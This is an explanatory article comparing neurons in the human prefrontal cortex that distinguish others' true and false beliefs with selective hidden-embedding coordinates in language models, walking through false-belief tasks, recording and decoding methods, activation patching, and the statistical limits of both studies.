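# Belief-Encoding Units in Language Models and Theory-of-Mind Neurons in the Human Prefrontal Cortex

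## What are belief-encoding units, and how are they looked for?

A belief-encoding unit is a single element of a brain or an artificial neural network whose activity differs reliably depending on whether another person's belief is true or false. In a brain, the element is a neuron. In a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, it is one number in the long lists of numbers that the program computes as it reads. The term refers only to this correlation and does not imply that the unit represents beliefs. Such units matter to the study of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others.

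In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) reported neurons of this kind in patients undergoing brain surgery. In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) reported similar behaviour in the internal values of language models and called it a parallel. The two systems are very different but show similar statistics on similar stories. What this implies about what each system represents, and whether either has the concept of belief, depends largely on how the stories work and what each kind of measurement can detect.

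### Tom and the jar

The example used throughout is a story from the 2021 experiment. You and Tom see a jar on a table. Tom leaves, and while he is out you move the jar to a cupboard. Where does Tom think the jar is?

Tom thinks the jar is on the table because he did not see it being moved. This is a false-belief task, a test in which the right answer depends on a character's outdated belief, not on the present state of the world. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989), drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, explains that the belief must be false because a person could answer correctly about a true belief by ignoring Tom and naming the place where the jar really is. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment for children in 1983. In Zaitchik-Samet's version, with puppets and hidden cookies, the youngest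 three-year-olds answered correctly 20% of the time, children of about four 80% of the time, and children approaching five every time. All the wrong answers gave the cookies' real location.

The true-belief version uses the same question with a different story. Tom leaves, and you open the jar but don't move it. Tom still thinks it is on the table, and he is right. In another form of true-belief story, Tom stays, watches the jar go into the cupboard and correctly believes it is there. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave stories of this second form to the language model GPT-3 in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*

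The choice between the two forms affects what a result can mean. When Tom is out in both versions, the answer is "table" both times, but the jar moves only in the false-belief version. A unit that tracked only the jar's movements would therefore separate true from false beliefs, even if it had nothing to do with Tom's mind. When Tom watches the move in the true-belief version, the jar moves both times but the answer differs, so a unit that tracked only the answer word would also separate them.

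The false-photograph control addresses the first of these worries. You photograph the jar on the table, move it to the cupboard, and then ask where the jar is in the picture. The story again contains an outdated record of the jar's position, but the record is a photograph instead of a belief. Zaitchik-Samet devised the task to find out whether young children had trouble with minds in particular, and preschoolers found photographs no easier than beliefs. The last condition is a true-photograph version, in which the jar stays on the table.

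| Trial | What happens | Question | Right answer | Where the jar is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Tom leaves; you move the jar | Where does Tom think the jar is? | Table | Cupboard |
| True belief | Tom leaves; you open the jar and leave it there | Where does Tom think the jar is? | Table | Table |
| False photograph | You photograph the jar, then move it | Where is the jar in the picture? | Table | Cupboard |
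| True photograph | You photograph the jar, then open it and leave it there | Where is the jar in the picture? | Table | Table |

Comparing belief trials with photograph trials should isolate what thinking about a mind adds to thinking about a record. Comparing false with true beliefs should isolate sensitivity to a belief that does not match the world. Comparing false with true photographs isolates divergence, a mismatch between any kind of stored representation and the present state of the world, in a story where nobody's belief is at issue. A unit that responds to divergence in general should distinguish false from true photographs as well as false from true beliefs, while a unit specific to beliefs should distinguish only false from true beliefs.

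The match between photograph and belief is imperfect, though, because an old photograph is still a true record of the moment it was taken, whereas Tom's belief is wrong about the jar now. Psychologists have argued about this for decades. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, took up the dispute after experiments in which children with autism failed false-belief tests but passed the photograph task. To get a closer match, Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Non-Specificity and Theory of Mind*, used an electric sign that turned to point at the box holding an object. The experimenter then unplugged the sign and swapped the boxes, so the sign pointed to the wrong box and, like Tom's belief, was wrong about the present.

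Comparing false with true beliefs is also ambiguous, because a difference in brain activity could have either of two causes. Arioli, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023), in *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, point out that in a false-belief trial the participant both works out Tom's view and faces a conflict between that view and their own. They add that a photograph control, which contains a perceptual conflict, may not cancel out the social one.

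### Scans, electrodes and firing rates

Most of what neuroscientists know about where the brain handles such stories comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They find the relevant areas with a localizer, which compares responses to two sets of stimuli and picks out the regions that respond more to one set. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* uses a typical localizer. Participants read ten-second stories, some about a character whose belief may be false and some about a photograph or map whose contents may be false, and then judge a statement true or false.

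The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) come up repeatedly. The TPJ is where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, behind and above the ear. The dmPFC is the upper inner part of the frontal lobe, where the 2021 study made its recordings. Arioli and colleagues pooled 33 studies (769 participants) that compared beliefs with physical or perceptual matters, and found consistent activity in the dmPFC, the TPJ on both sides, the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and the front of the temporal lobes. In 17 studies that compared false with true beliefs, the activity was in the dmPFC and around the left TPJ.

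Those two results come mostly from different parts of the frontal cortex. Each comparison produced a frontal cluster of more than 12,000 cubic millimetres, but the two clusters overlapped in only two places, of 32 and 8 cubic millimetres, and the activity for false against true beliefs lay farther back. Activity in this part of the brain also doesn't necessarily mean that it is modelling a mind. Isoda and Noritake (2013), in *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states*, list other work that the region may be doing during these tasks, such as holding back one's own point of view, keeping self and other apart, and predicting under uncertainty, all three of which the story of Tom requires.

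fMRI scans also blur neural activity in time and space. Davis, Kana and Szaflarski (2025), in *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, describe the fMRI signal as an indirect measure of neural activity that typically resolves events only to within one to three seconds. The McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans* (2021) explains that each measurement also sums over many thousands of neurons, though neighbouring neurons may be doing quite different things. An electrode fine enough to pick up one cell avoids the blur. A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. In one group of 32 neurons in the 2021 study, the average rate was about 1.5. At that rate, a neuron fires once or twice, or not at all, in a one-second window during the question about Tom.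 A single trial therefore reveals very little, and any claim about a neuron rests on statistics over many stories.

### Vectors, coordinates and attention heads

The language models in this comparison are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, an ordered list of numbers that runs to several thousand entries in larger models. Each layer computes an update to every token's vector and adds it to that vector, which therefore accumulates information from layer to layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Given the story and the words "Tom thinks the jar is on the", a model that handles the task should give "table"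 a higher logit than the competing word.

A token's hidden embedding is its vector after a given layer, and each number in that vector is a coordinate. Jamali, Williams and Cai treated each coordinate at each layer as an "artificial neuron" and its value as the counterpart of a firing rate. They chose this correspondence to set up the comparison, although a coordinate doesn't spike and, unlike a firing rate, can be negative.

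Information travels from earlier tokens to later ones through attention heads, which are components of each layer. A head gives each earlier token a weight and passes along a weighted mixture of the tokens' information. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) mainly studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all. In the Tom experiment, the question "Where does Tom think the jar is?" has the same words after the true-belief story as after the false-belief story, so its tokens enter the first layer with the same word vectors. If their hidden embeddings differ in later layers, attention must have brought the difference in from the story.

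### From a difference to a cause

The simplest property to look for is selectivity, a reliable difference in a unit's activity between two kinds of trial. For their models, Jamali, Williams and Cai used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every true-belief trial with every false-belief trial and counts how often the unit's activity is higher in the true-belief trial. With 38 trials of each kind there are 1,444 pairs, and a unit whose activity doesn't differ between the two kinds should be higher in the true-belief trial in about half of them. At the usual 0.05 threshold, about one in twenty units with no real difference will also pass the test, so a count of selective units means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance.

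In decoding, a researcher trains a classifier, a simple statistical rule, to guess from recorded activity whether a trial was a true-belief or a false-belief one, and then tests it on trials it has not seen. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, random guessing is right 50% of the time. The 2021 study trained on 80% of the trials, tested on the other 20%, and repeated this 200 times with different random splits. If the classifier does better than chance, the activity contains information about the kind of trial, though that information may be spread over many units that show no clear effect individually. Researchers can also decode more than the kind of trial. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on the attention heads of two small models in 2024 and could separately decode what a story's protagonist believed and what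 was really the case.

In cross-decoding, researchers train the classifier on one contrast and test it on another. For example, they might train it to tell true beliefs from false ones, then test it on true and false photographs. If it still works, the activity differs between true and false in a similar way for both. If accuracy falls to chance, the pattern that separated the beliefs does not separate the photographs, although another pattern in the same units might.

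None of this shows that the system uses the information. If one coordinate in a model rises whenever an object in a story is moved, a classifier could use it to sort the Tom stories perfectly, even though the model might compute its answer from other coordinates. A neuron that fired whenever a participant had to hold back their own knowledge of the cupboard would look just as informative. Decoding cannot establish whether selectivity and performance are causally related, although Jamali, Williams and Cai introduced their decoding analysis as a way to examine that question. Establishing a causal relation requires interfering with the system.

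Ablation tests whether a system needs certain units by disabling them, usually by setting them to zero, and seeing what the system can no longer do. GGBA's *EPFL researchers uncover language neurons in AI that echo the human brain* reports that language models became nearly incoherent when researchers removed the units most selective for language, which were under 1% of the total. Ablation can show that performance depends on certain units if removing the same number of randomly chosen units does less harm. In patients, surgeons can briefly disrupt a small area of cortex with an electric current to test whether that area is needed, but this is far coarser than targeting single neurons.

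Activation patching is more delicate. It replaces part of a model's activity on one input with its activity on another, to test what that part causes. Sahin and colleagues did this one attention head at a time, and their procedure carries over directly to Tom. Take a target story in which Tom watches the jar go from the table to the cupboard, and a source story in which he misses the move. Run the source story and save one head's output at the last token. Then run the target story, but put the saved output in place of the head's own and let the remaining layers finish their work. Write T and C for the logits of "table" and "cupboard" on the untouched target story, and T* and C* for the logits after the swap. The head's score is

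(T* − C*) − (T − C).

If "table" trailed "cupboard" by 3 before the swap and by 1 after it, the score is +2, which means that head's output pushed the model toward the answer it would give if Tom had missed the move. The researcher then repeats this for every other head.

A positive score doesn't show what information the head passed on. It may have been something like "Tom is out of date", or only the word "table". To tell these apart, Sahin and colleagues use pairs of stories with the same correct answer, here "table". In the source story, Tom sees the jar on the table but doesn't see it being moved to the cupboard. In the target story, he sees it in the cupboard and watches it being moved to the table. Copying the head's output from the source to the target should change nothing if the head carries only the word. If it carries the information that Tom is out of date, the model should shift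 toward "cupboard", which is correct in neither story.

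## What did the recordings from human prefrontal neurons find?

The 2021 recordings came from people who were awake during surgery for deep brain stimulation, which treats movement disorders with an electrode that sends pulses to a structure far below the cortex. To find the right spot for the electrode, surgeons lower fine wires through the frontal lobe and follow the activity of the neurons along the way. Jamali and colleagues paused the wires in the cortex and had the patients answer questions about stories like the one about Tom.

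Eleven patients did the main task, and four others did a version with extra conditions. The eleven were aged 32 to 73. Seven had essential tremor, three had Parkinson's disease and one had dystonia, which causes involuntary muscle contractions. The researchers excluded candidates whose scores on standard cognitive tests fell outside the normal range for their age.

### One second of a question

Each patient had five tungsten wires, which a small motor moved in steps of a tenth of a millimetre or less. When a wire came close enough to a neuron to pick up its spikes, the team held it there for four or five minutes to check that the signal was stable. They did not select neurons for responding to the stories, so the percentages below describe whatever neurons the wires happened to reach. One wire usually picks up more than one neuron, and the researchers told them apart by the shapes of their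 spikes. They recorded about 12 neurons per session, for a total of 212 in the main task and another 112 in the extra conditions.

The patients heard recorded stories of just under eight seconds, each followed by a question of about two seconds. The same story could lead to "Where does Tom believe the jar is?" or to "Where do you think the jar is?", so a patient could not reliably prepare the answer before hearing the question. Fourteen healthy volunteers who heard the questions without the stories, and chose between two answers, were right 52.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The patients were right on about 80% of trials and did equally well on beliefs and photographs.

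The main analysis used a one-second window starting 200 milliseconds after the question began. On average, this window closes about three-quarters of a second before the patient finishes hearing the question. The question is worded identically in true-belief and false-belief trials, so, as with the models, any difference in firing between them has to come from the story. The results for true against false beliefs hardly changed when the researchers instead aligned the recordings with the word that completes the question's meaning ("jar", for example) or with the end of the question.

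### The Fisher discriminant and the permutation test

To see how well the firing in that second could identify the kind of trial, the team used a Fisher discriminant. This method finds the weighted sum of several measurements that best separates two groups. Suppose x is the list of firing rates of several neurons on one trial, and v is a list of weights, one per neuron. Multiplying each rate by its weight and adding up gives the trial a single score. The method chooses the weights that make

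(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

as large as possible. S_B measures how far apart the averages of the two groups lie, and S_W measures how much the trials vary within each group. A trial that scores above a threshold counts as a false-belief trial, and one below it as a true-belief trial. With a single neuron and a single firing rate there is nothing to weigh, and the method comes down to choosing a cutoff.

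Even a neuron that doubles its firing can be a poor guide to belief type by itself, but combining several such neurons improves accuracy. In an invented example, a neuron fires twice on average in the window after false-belief stories and once after true-belief stories, with purely random variation around those averages (a Poisson distribution). The best rule is to guess "false belief" whenever the neuron fires at least twice, which is right on 59% of the false-belief trials and 74% of the true-belief trials, or about 67% overall. Ten such neurons, each varying independently, would together allow about 91%.

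Some neurons will look informative by luck, and the permutation test estimates how often this happens. The researchers randomly shuffled the trial labels, so "true" and "false" no longer matched the trials, and reran the whole decoding procedure many times to see what accuracies luck can produce. They counted a neuron as selective if its real accuracy fell in the top 2.5% of the accuracies from shuffled data. By that standard, about five of the 212 neurons should pass on any contrast even if none carries information.

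### True and false beliefs

Far more than five neurons passed. On the broadest contrast, between questions about someone's belief and questions about a photograph or another physical fact, 42 neurons were selective, and a classifier using them together identified the kind of trial 83% of the time. This is the weaker of the two main results because the two kinds of question use different words. "Where does Tom think the jar is?" and "Where is the jar in the picture?" sound different during the second in which the researchers measured firing. The researchers varied the wording, using "he" for "Tom" and "believe" for "think", but a neuron that responds to verbs of thinking or to the word "picture" could still pass. The frontal lobe contains neurons with linguistic preferences. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* describes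 later work by Williams's group in which some of 579 frontal and temporal neurons tracked parts of speech while patients built sentences.

The contrast between true and false beliefs avoids this problem, and 49 neurons, or 23%, were selective for it. Decoding from all 49 reached 78% accuracy. Replacing the Fisher method with a t-test or a rank-sum test gave similar counts of 47 and 45 neurons. Decoding accuracy also changed little when any one of the eleven patients was left out.

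The 78% accuracy is uncertain. The 49 neurons were not all recorded in one patient, so the researchers built an artificial population by combining the firing of different neurons on different trials of the same kind as if it had happened at once. They call the result a lower bound because this procedure discards any information in how neurons vary together. But shared variation can also make a real population less informative than an artificial one, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The 78% may also be inflated because the team picked these 49 neurons for separating the trials, then measured how well the same neurons separated them as a group. They describe no separate set of trials for picking the neurons, and any neurons that were picked by chance would raise the group's accuracy. The finding of 49 selective neurons, when five were expected by chance, is more reliable evidence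 than the 78%.

In these stories, the neurons could have been registering only the jar's movement. To test this, a fifth of the belief trials used a story in which Tom leaves and you move the jar to the cupboard, but he watches you through the window, so his belief is true even though the jar has moved. The activity of the 49 neurons distinguished these stories from ordinary false-belief stories with 77% accuracy, almost the same as before. Because the jar moves in both kinds of story, its movement cannot explain this result, and the upcoming answer cannot explain the earlier one. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the firing depended on what Tom knew. The results matched less closely for individual neurons. The correlation between a neuron's accuracy on one comparison and its accuracy on the other was 0.3, so one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

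Four patients also heard second-order stories, which concern a belief about a belief. For example, Mary and Tom see a jar, Tom leaves, Mary moves it, and Tom comes back. Where does Mary think Tom will look? These questions take an extra step of reasoning, so a neuron that responded to effort should fire differently. In 32 neurons, the average rates for the two kinds of story were 1.47 and 1.49 spikes per second, and decoding was about equally accurate for both. In the main group, firing also showed no relation to the length of the story, the number of people in it or the number of objects to remember. Mental effort in general is therefore unlikely to explain the neurons' responses, although a sample of 32 neurons from four people could miss a small difference.

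### What the belief is about

Jamali and colleagues also tested whether the firing carried information about the content of the belief. Some stories were about where a thing is and others about what it is. In one story about what a thing is, you replace the jar with an apple while Tom is away, and the question is what he believes is on the table. Of the 49 neurons, 60% distinguished true from false beliefs about what a thing is, and 34% distinguished true from false beliefs about where it is. They then sorted the things characters were thinking about into six groups: common objects, containers, foods, places, animals and appearances such as "red". A classifier could tell one group from all the others 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

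The researchers combined four such decisions into one figure: whether the question was about a belief, whether the belief was false, whether it concerned a place or an identity, and which group the thing belonged to. All four were correct on 36% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing between two options each time. A classifier that was right 77% of the time on each decision would also get all four right about that often, so the combined figure is no more impressive than the separate ones.

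The classifier therefore decoded the content of a belief only in broad categories. Its last decision was between, say, "a container" and "anything else", so it could not identify a specific belief, such as Tom's belief that the jar is in the cupboard. Some of the information it used may not concern beliefs. Questions about places tend to begin with "where" and questions about identity with "what", so the wording of the question could provide a clue. The thing Tom has in mind is also usually the word the patient is about to say, so a neuron involved in choosing or preparing that word could help the classifier with the last decision.

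### Right and wrong answers

The patients got about a fifth of the questions wrong, so the researchers could test whether the recordings were related to the patients' performance. Using equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly answered trials, they decoded true against false beliefs with 72% accuracy when the patient answered correctly and 56% when the patient did not. For all four decisions together, accuracy was 37% on correctly answered trials and 13% on the others. Askham (2021), in *Single neurons may power key 'theory of mind' skills*, quotes Williams as saying, "You can almost predict whether the participant is going to get the answer correct".

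One would expect this if patients used these neurons to work out what Tom believes, but also if they sometimes stopped listening. Someone who misses the sentence about moving the jar will probably answer wrongly, and none of their neurons can then distinguish the false-belief story from the true-belief one. Jamali and colleagues argue that lapses of attention do not explain the result, because the neurons' average firing rate did not differ between right and wrong answers. But a patient can miss a sentence without that average changing.

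Another result makes inattention look more likely. Decoding also got worse on wrong answers for the neurons that separated belief questions from photograph questions. A patient can tell these apart from the question alone, without working out anything about Tom, so if the firing no longer reflects that difference, the patient may not have been following the question. A useful control would be to check whether neurons selective for true against false photographs also lose accuracy when patients get photograph questions wrong, which would suggest that the drop has little to do with reasoning about minds.

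The McGovern Institute's adapted press release *Individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans identified* (2021) calls the neurons "critical for social reasoning". The recordings do not support the word "critical", because the researchers did not switch any neurons off.

### Photographs and one's own beliefs

Two further tests were meant to show that the signal is specific to other people's beliefs. The first used the photograph stories, and only 11 of the 49 neurons also distinguished false from true photographs. The second used the 112 neurons from the four additional patients, who also heard stories about themselves. In one story, you see a jar on a table, it falls to the floor after you leave the kitchen, and you are asked where you will expect to find it. People can't hold a belief they know to be false, so the patients had to imagine being mistaken. Of these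 neurons, 30 distinguished true from false beliefs of others, 31 distinguished true from false imagined beliefs of the patient's own, and 10 did both. Jamali and colleagues call the two groups "largely distinct".

Eleven of the 49 belief neurons were also selective for photographs, about as many as expected if the two kinds of selectivity were unrelated. In the whole sample, 46 of the 212 neurons, or 21.7%, were selective for photographs. Applying that share to the 49 belief neurons gives 49 × 46 / 212, or 10.6 neurons. The same calculation for the second test gives an expected overlap of 30 × 31 / 112, or 8.3 neurons.

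| Second contrast | Neurons recorded | Selective for others' beliefs | Selective for second contrast | Expected overlap if independent | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false photographs | 212 | 49 | 46 | 10.6 | 11 |
| One's own true or false beliefs | 112 | 30 | 31 | 8.3 | 10 |

In both cases the overlap is about what chance would produce. "Distinct" here can only mean statistically independent, in that a neuron's selectivity for beliefs doesn't predict its selectivity for photographs. Among the belief neurons, 22.4% passed the photograph test, compared with 21.5% of all the others. If the brain had separate sets of cells for beliefs and photographs, the overlap should be well below the 10.6 neurons expected by chance. An overlap of six or fewer would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

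The published P values, 0.36 for photographs and 0.14 for the self, fit this reading. If the groups are independent, the probability of an overlap larger than the actual one is 0.36 for photographs and 0.15 for the self. The tests evidently checked whether the overlap was larger than chance, and neither result was significant. They provide no evidence that the overlap was smaller than chance.

Independence still counts against the idea that the belief neurons are general detectors of outdated records, because most of the 49 should then have responded to photographs too. Cross-decoding is further evidence against it, since a classifier trained on true and false beliefs of others performed at chance on photographs (50%) and on the patient's own beliefs (49%). So even when a neuron is selective for both contrasts, its firing does not change in a way that carries over from one to the other. For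 instance, it might fire more for a false belief and less for a false photograph.

The tests do not show a set of neurons reserved for other minds. The wires recorded almost as many neurons selective for photographs as for beliefs, and the two kinds of selectivity were scattered through the same tissue and combined at random in the same cells. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and it is common in the prefrontal cortex. The 38 belief neurons that failed the photograph test are not proven specialists either, because a cell that fires once or twice in the window can carry some information and still easily miss a statistical threshold. When the paper came out, the neuroscientist Michael Platt, who had no part in it, told Askham that the information seemed "very, very specific" to understanding another person's perspective. That fairly describes the signal the classifier used but is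 too strong a description of the cells. Williams said in the McGovern Institute article that not all the things these neurons do "are involved in social reasoning".

### Where the electrodes were

The 2021 paper placed the recordings in the dmPFC, 6 millimetres left of the midline, 49 millimetres in front of the origin of a standard brain map and 42 millimetres above it. This location fits a role in theory of mind. An imaging study, *The impact of incidental anxiety on the neural signature of mentalizing*, compared stories about beliefs with stories about outcomes and found a peak of activity about 7 millimetres away.

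In June 2023 the researchers published a correction after reconstructing the recording sites on a three-dimensional model of the brain. The wires had been farther back, farther to the side and more spread out than they first thought. The sites ran along the superior frontal gyrus, the long ridge at the top of the frontal lobe, and reached its border with the next ridge outward. The activity that brain scans link to theory of mind generally lies in front of these sites. The sites were near the theory-of-mind regions reported in four of eight earlier imaging papers and outside those reported in the other four.

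The correction does not change the neuronal results, but the researchers draw two conclusions from the wires' new positions. First, the wires were probably not in tissue that specialises in social reasoning, which helps explain the mixture of social and non-social neurons. This fits the overlap counts well. Second, and more boldly, they suggest that the regions seen in scans may be specialised for inferring what others think, while the neurons they recorded may be "more centrally involved in theory of mind performance". They cite the link between decoding and correct answers as evidence.

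This second conclusion is hard to accept on that evidence, because showing that one region matters more for performance than another requires recordings from both, and the study did not record inside the regions that the scans identify. The link with correct answers may also reflect attention. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* found that people can still reason about others' thinking in a strategic game even after damage to that region.

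The correction makes the phrase "dmPFC theory-of-mind neurons" harder to justify. One reason to take a belief signal in these cells seriously was that they seemed to lie where two decades of brain scans had found activity during theory-of-mind tasks. Without that support, the evidence comes only from the contrasts between stories. However, the new positions may put the wires closer to an area that reacts to false beliefs than to the classic theory-of-mind region. Arioli and colleagues found that activity that distinguishes false from true beliefs lies farther back than activity that distinguishes beliefs from physical facts, and two of the four imaging papers whose regions lay near the recordings had compared true and false beliefs. This explanation remains a guess without a direct comparison of coordinates.

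### Earlier work in monkeys and later work in patients

Studies in monkeys had found frontal neurons that carry information about another individual before 2021. Williams and Keren Haroush had reported neurons whose activity predicted an opponent's behaviour in a cooperative game. Falcone, Cirillo and colleagues (2017), in *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others' choices*, recorded 273 neurons while two macaques took turns with a human at a touchscreen. Two targets appeared on each turn, and the player had to reject the one chosen on the previous turn. In the pause before the move, some neurons fired according to the position of the coming choice only on the human's turns, and others only on the monkey's. Another 29 did so on both players' turns, and 12 of those preferred different positions depending on whose turn it was.

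These cells show that the monkey's brain keeps track of who is about to act. They do not need to represent anything in the human's mind, because the human played correctly 99% of the time, which made "what the human will choose" practically the same as "the correct target on the human's turn". Falcone and colleagues deliberately designed a task that a monkey could follow without reasoning about beliefs. This was a reasonable choice given that *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, a review, describes experiments in which macaques gave no sign of attributing false beliefs. Monkey recordings therefore make the human result more plausible but cannot confirm the part about beliefs.

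*Domain-specific representation of social inference by neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) is the closest later study in humans. The researchers recorded 726 neurons in the amygdala, hippocampus and two areas of the medial frontal cortex of 14 surgical patients. The patients looked at photographs of faces and hands and answered "why" questions about a state of mind, such as whether the person is admiring someone, or "how" questions about something visible, such as whether the person is smiling. The same picture can be used for both kinds of question, so a difference in firing cannot come from what the patient sees. In the medial frontal areas, 17.9% of the neurons fired differently for the two kinds of question. The "why" questions were harder and took longer to answer, but the results were similar when the researchers accounted for response time.

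Some patients also saw natural scenes with nobody in them, where the "why" question might be whether a thunderstorm was the cause. In the medial frontal cortex, a classifier trained to separate "why" from "how" questions on faces was 68% accurate on hands but at chance on scenes. Cao and colleagues conclude that inference about people and inference about the rest of the world rely on different neurons. However, as in the 2021 study, the overlap between the two sets of neurons is about what would be expected if they were independent. Of 107 medial frontal neurons tested with scenes, 18 were selective for the scene questions. Of the 19 selective for faces, 3 were also selective for scenes, compared with 3.2 predicted by independence. Of the 16 selective for hands, 3 were also selective for scenes, compared with a predicted 2.7. Two research groups, with different patients, tasks and recording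 sites, have thus found social signals that do not carry over to a non-social control, but neither group's counts suggest that the neurons carrying these signals are less likely than others to respond to non-social content.

The 2024 study supports the general picture from the 2021 study but does not repeat its central finding, because its questions concern motives and feelings and nobody in its pictures has a false belief. Another recent experiment, described in a review by Davis and colleagues, used larger electrodes that pick up many cells at once. Sixteen patients judged whether statements such as "I am honest" and "My neighbor is honest" were true. The same sites in the dmPFC responded equally strongly to both kinds of statement, but for longer when the judgement was about someone else. This result is compatible with the single-cell results, since neurons with different preferences can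 lie side by side under one large electrode, but it does not bear on true and false beliefs either.

No one appears to have published a replication of the belief recordings. Opportunities are rare because a replication needs patients who are awake, willing to answer the task's questions, and undergoing surgery that passes through the right part of the cortex. In 2025, Davis and colleagues still described the field of intracranial recording of social thought as small. The evidence for neurons that separate others' true beliefs from their false ones therefore comes from one laboratory and 15 patients. Jamali and colleagues share the data only on request.

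## What did the matching study of language models find?

Two years after the brain recordings, Mohsen Jamali and Ziv Williams tried a similar analysis on language models. Their September 2023 paper with Jing Cai, a colleague at Massachusetts General Hospital, introduced the comparison between neurons and the coordinates of a hidden embedding. The three researchers gave each model a story and a question, read its internal values for the question, and looked for values that differed between true and false beliefs.

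The researchers tested sixteen open models, which anyone can download and inspect, from the Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 families. The largest has 40 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They compared the six large models, which have at least 12 billion parameters, with the other ten, which have 7 billion or fewer. Other developers had trained several of the models further, for example on people's conversations with chatbots.

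### How well the models answered

The study used 76 trials in 38 pairs, adapted from the stories the patients had heard. In one pair, Charles leaves his wallet on the counter as he walks out of a store. The wallet then falls on the floor (false belief) or nobody touches it (true belief), and Charles returns. In another pair, Ned and you photograph an apple on a tree, and the wind blows the apple down. Ned has either left and is "unaware" of this (false belief) or watches it with you (true belief). So in some true-belief stories nothing moves, and in others the character sees the object move. This mix is a strength, because neither the object's movement nor the answer word can distinguish false-belief from true-belief trials in every pair. The researchers do not report how many pairs took each form.

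The two stories in a pair have the same number of words. The paper gives the lengths as 81 to 191 words, but these are almost certainly character counts, because its printed examples have 17 to 29 words and the shortest is exactly 81 characters long.

Many of these models continue a text and might ramble if asked a question. The researchers therefore gave them an unfinished sentence, such as "Charles will look for the wallet on the", and took whichever of "counter" and "floor" had the higher logit as the answer. A second unfinished sentence, "The wallet is on the", tested whether the model had kept track of where the wallet really was.

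| What the model had to complete | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | 70% | 55–79% |
| A true belief | 68% | 56–77% |
| A false belief | 52% | 26–69% |

The models averaged 52% on false-belief questions, about what guessing would give, but some scored much lower. The models had only two words to choose from, so a wrong answer was always the object's real location. The model that scored 26% therefore gave the real location about three times out of four, much like the youngest children in the experiment with puppets and hidden cookies.

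The best score, 69% (about 26 right answers out of 38), came from a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters that its developer had trained further for chat, roleplay and story-writing. If sixteen models all guessed, the best would get at least 26 right in roughly a quarter of experiments, so the top score means little by itself. The large models as a group did significantly better than the small ones (p = 0.01), which is firmer evidence of a real ability. But the average was only 70% even on plain facts, so some of the wrong answers about Charles's belief probably came from errors in tracking the wallet.

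### From embeddings to selective coordinates

For the internal measurements, the researchers returned to the wording the patients had heard, "Where will Charles look for the wallet?". They fed in the story and the question together and collected the hidden embedding of every token at every layer. They then averaged each coordinate over only the question's tokens, which left one number per coordinate, layer and trial.

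Each coordinate in each layer thus has 38 numbers from true-belief trials and 38 from false-belief trials. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all 76 from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the true-belief trials. If that sum is R₁, and the two groups have n₁ and n₂ trials, then

U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R₁ = 1,444 + 741 − R₁.

U is the number of pairings, out of 1,444, in which the false-belief trial has the higher value. At the 0.05 threshold, a coordinate passes if U is above about 911 or below about 533, so one kind of trial must have the higher value in at least 63% of the pairings. A coordinate can therefore count as selective even if its values for the two kinds of trial overlap heavily.

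The largest share of selective coordinates in any layer was 6.3%, in layer 25 of Falcon-40b. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters peaked at 5.6%, in layer 19. The peak share averaged 3.9% for the large models and 0.6% for the small ones. These shares are hard to compare with the 23% of neurons in the human study, partly because about 5% of unrelated units would pass a 0.05 significance threshold by chance.

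Falcon-40b had no selective coordinates from its input up to layer 8, and the LLaMA model had very few up to layer 9. This is partly because the question has the same words after both stories in a pair. At the input, the two sets of 38 numbers are therefore identical, so no coordinate can be selective.

The researchers also report that models with more selective coordinates answered false-belief questions better. Among models that scored above chance, they fitted a curve in which the share of selective coordinates grows exponentially with accuracy, but their estimate of its steepness, 6.1 ± 4.4, leaves its shape very uncertain. Larger models also tend to be better at language tasks in general, so more selective coordinates and better answers could both be effects of size. The two measures also come from different text. The models answered by completing a sentence, while the researchers measured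 selectivity using a question that the models never had to answer.

### Decoding the kind of trial

The next analysis used all the coordinates of a layer at once. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability, on three quarters of the story pairs and tested it on the rest. They kept both stories of a pair in the same set. They repeated this for 100 random splits per layer and averaged the results over all the layers of a model.

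Decoding accuracy averaged 75% in the large models and 67% in the small ones, with a maximum of 81% in Falcon-40b. The small models answered false-belief questions at or below chance, so their embeddings contained information about the kind of trial that their answers did not reflect. The classifier only had to tell whether the belief was true or false, and could do so without any information about where Charles thinks his wallet is.

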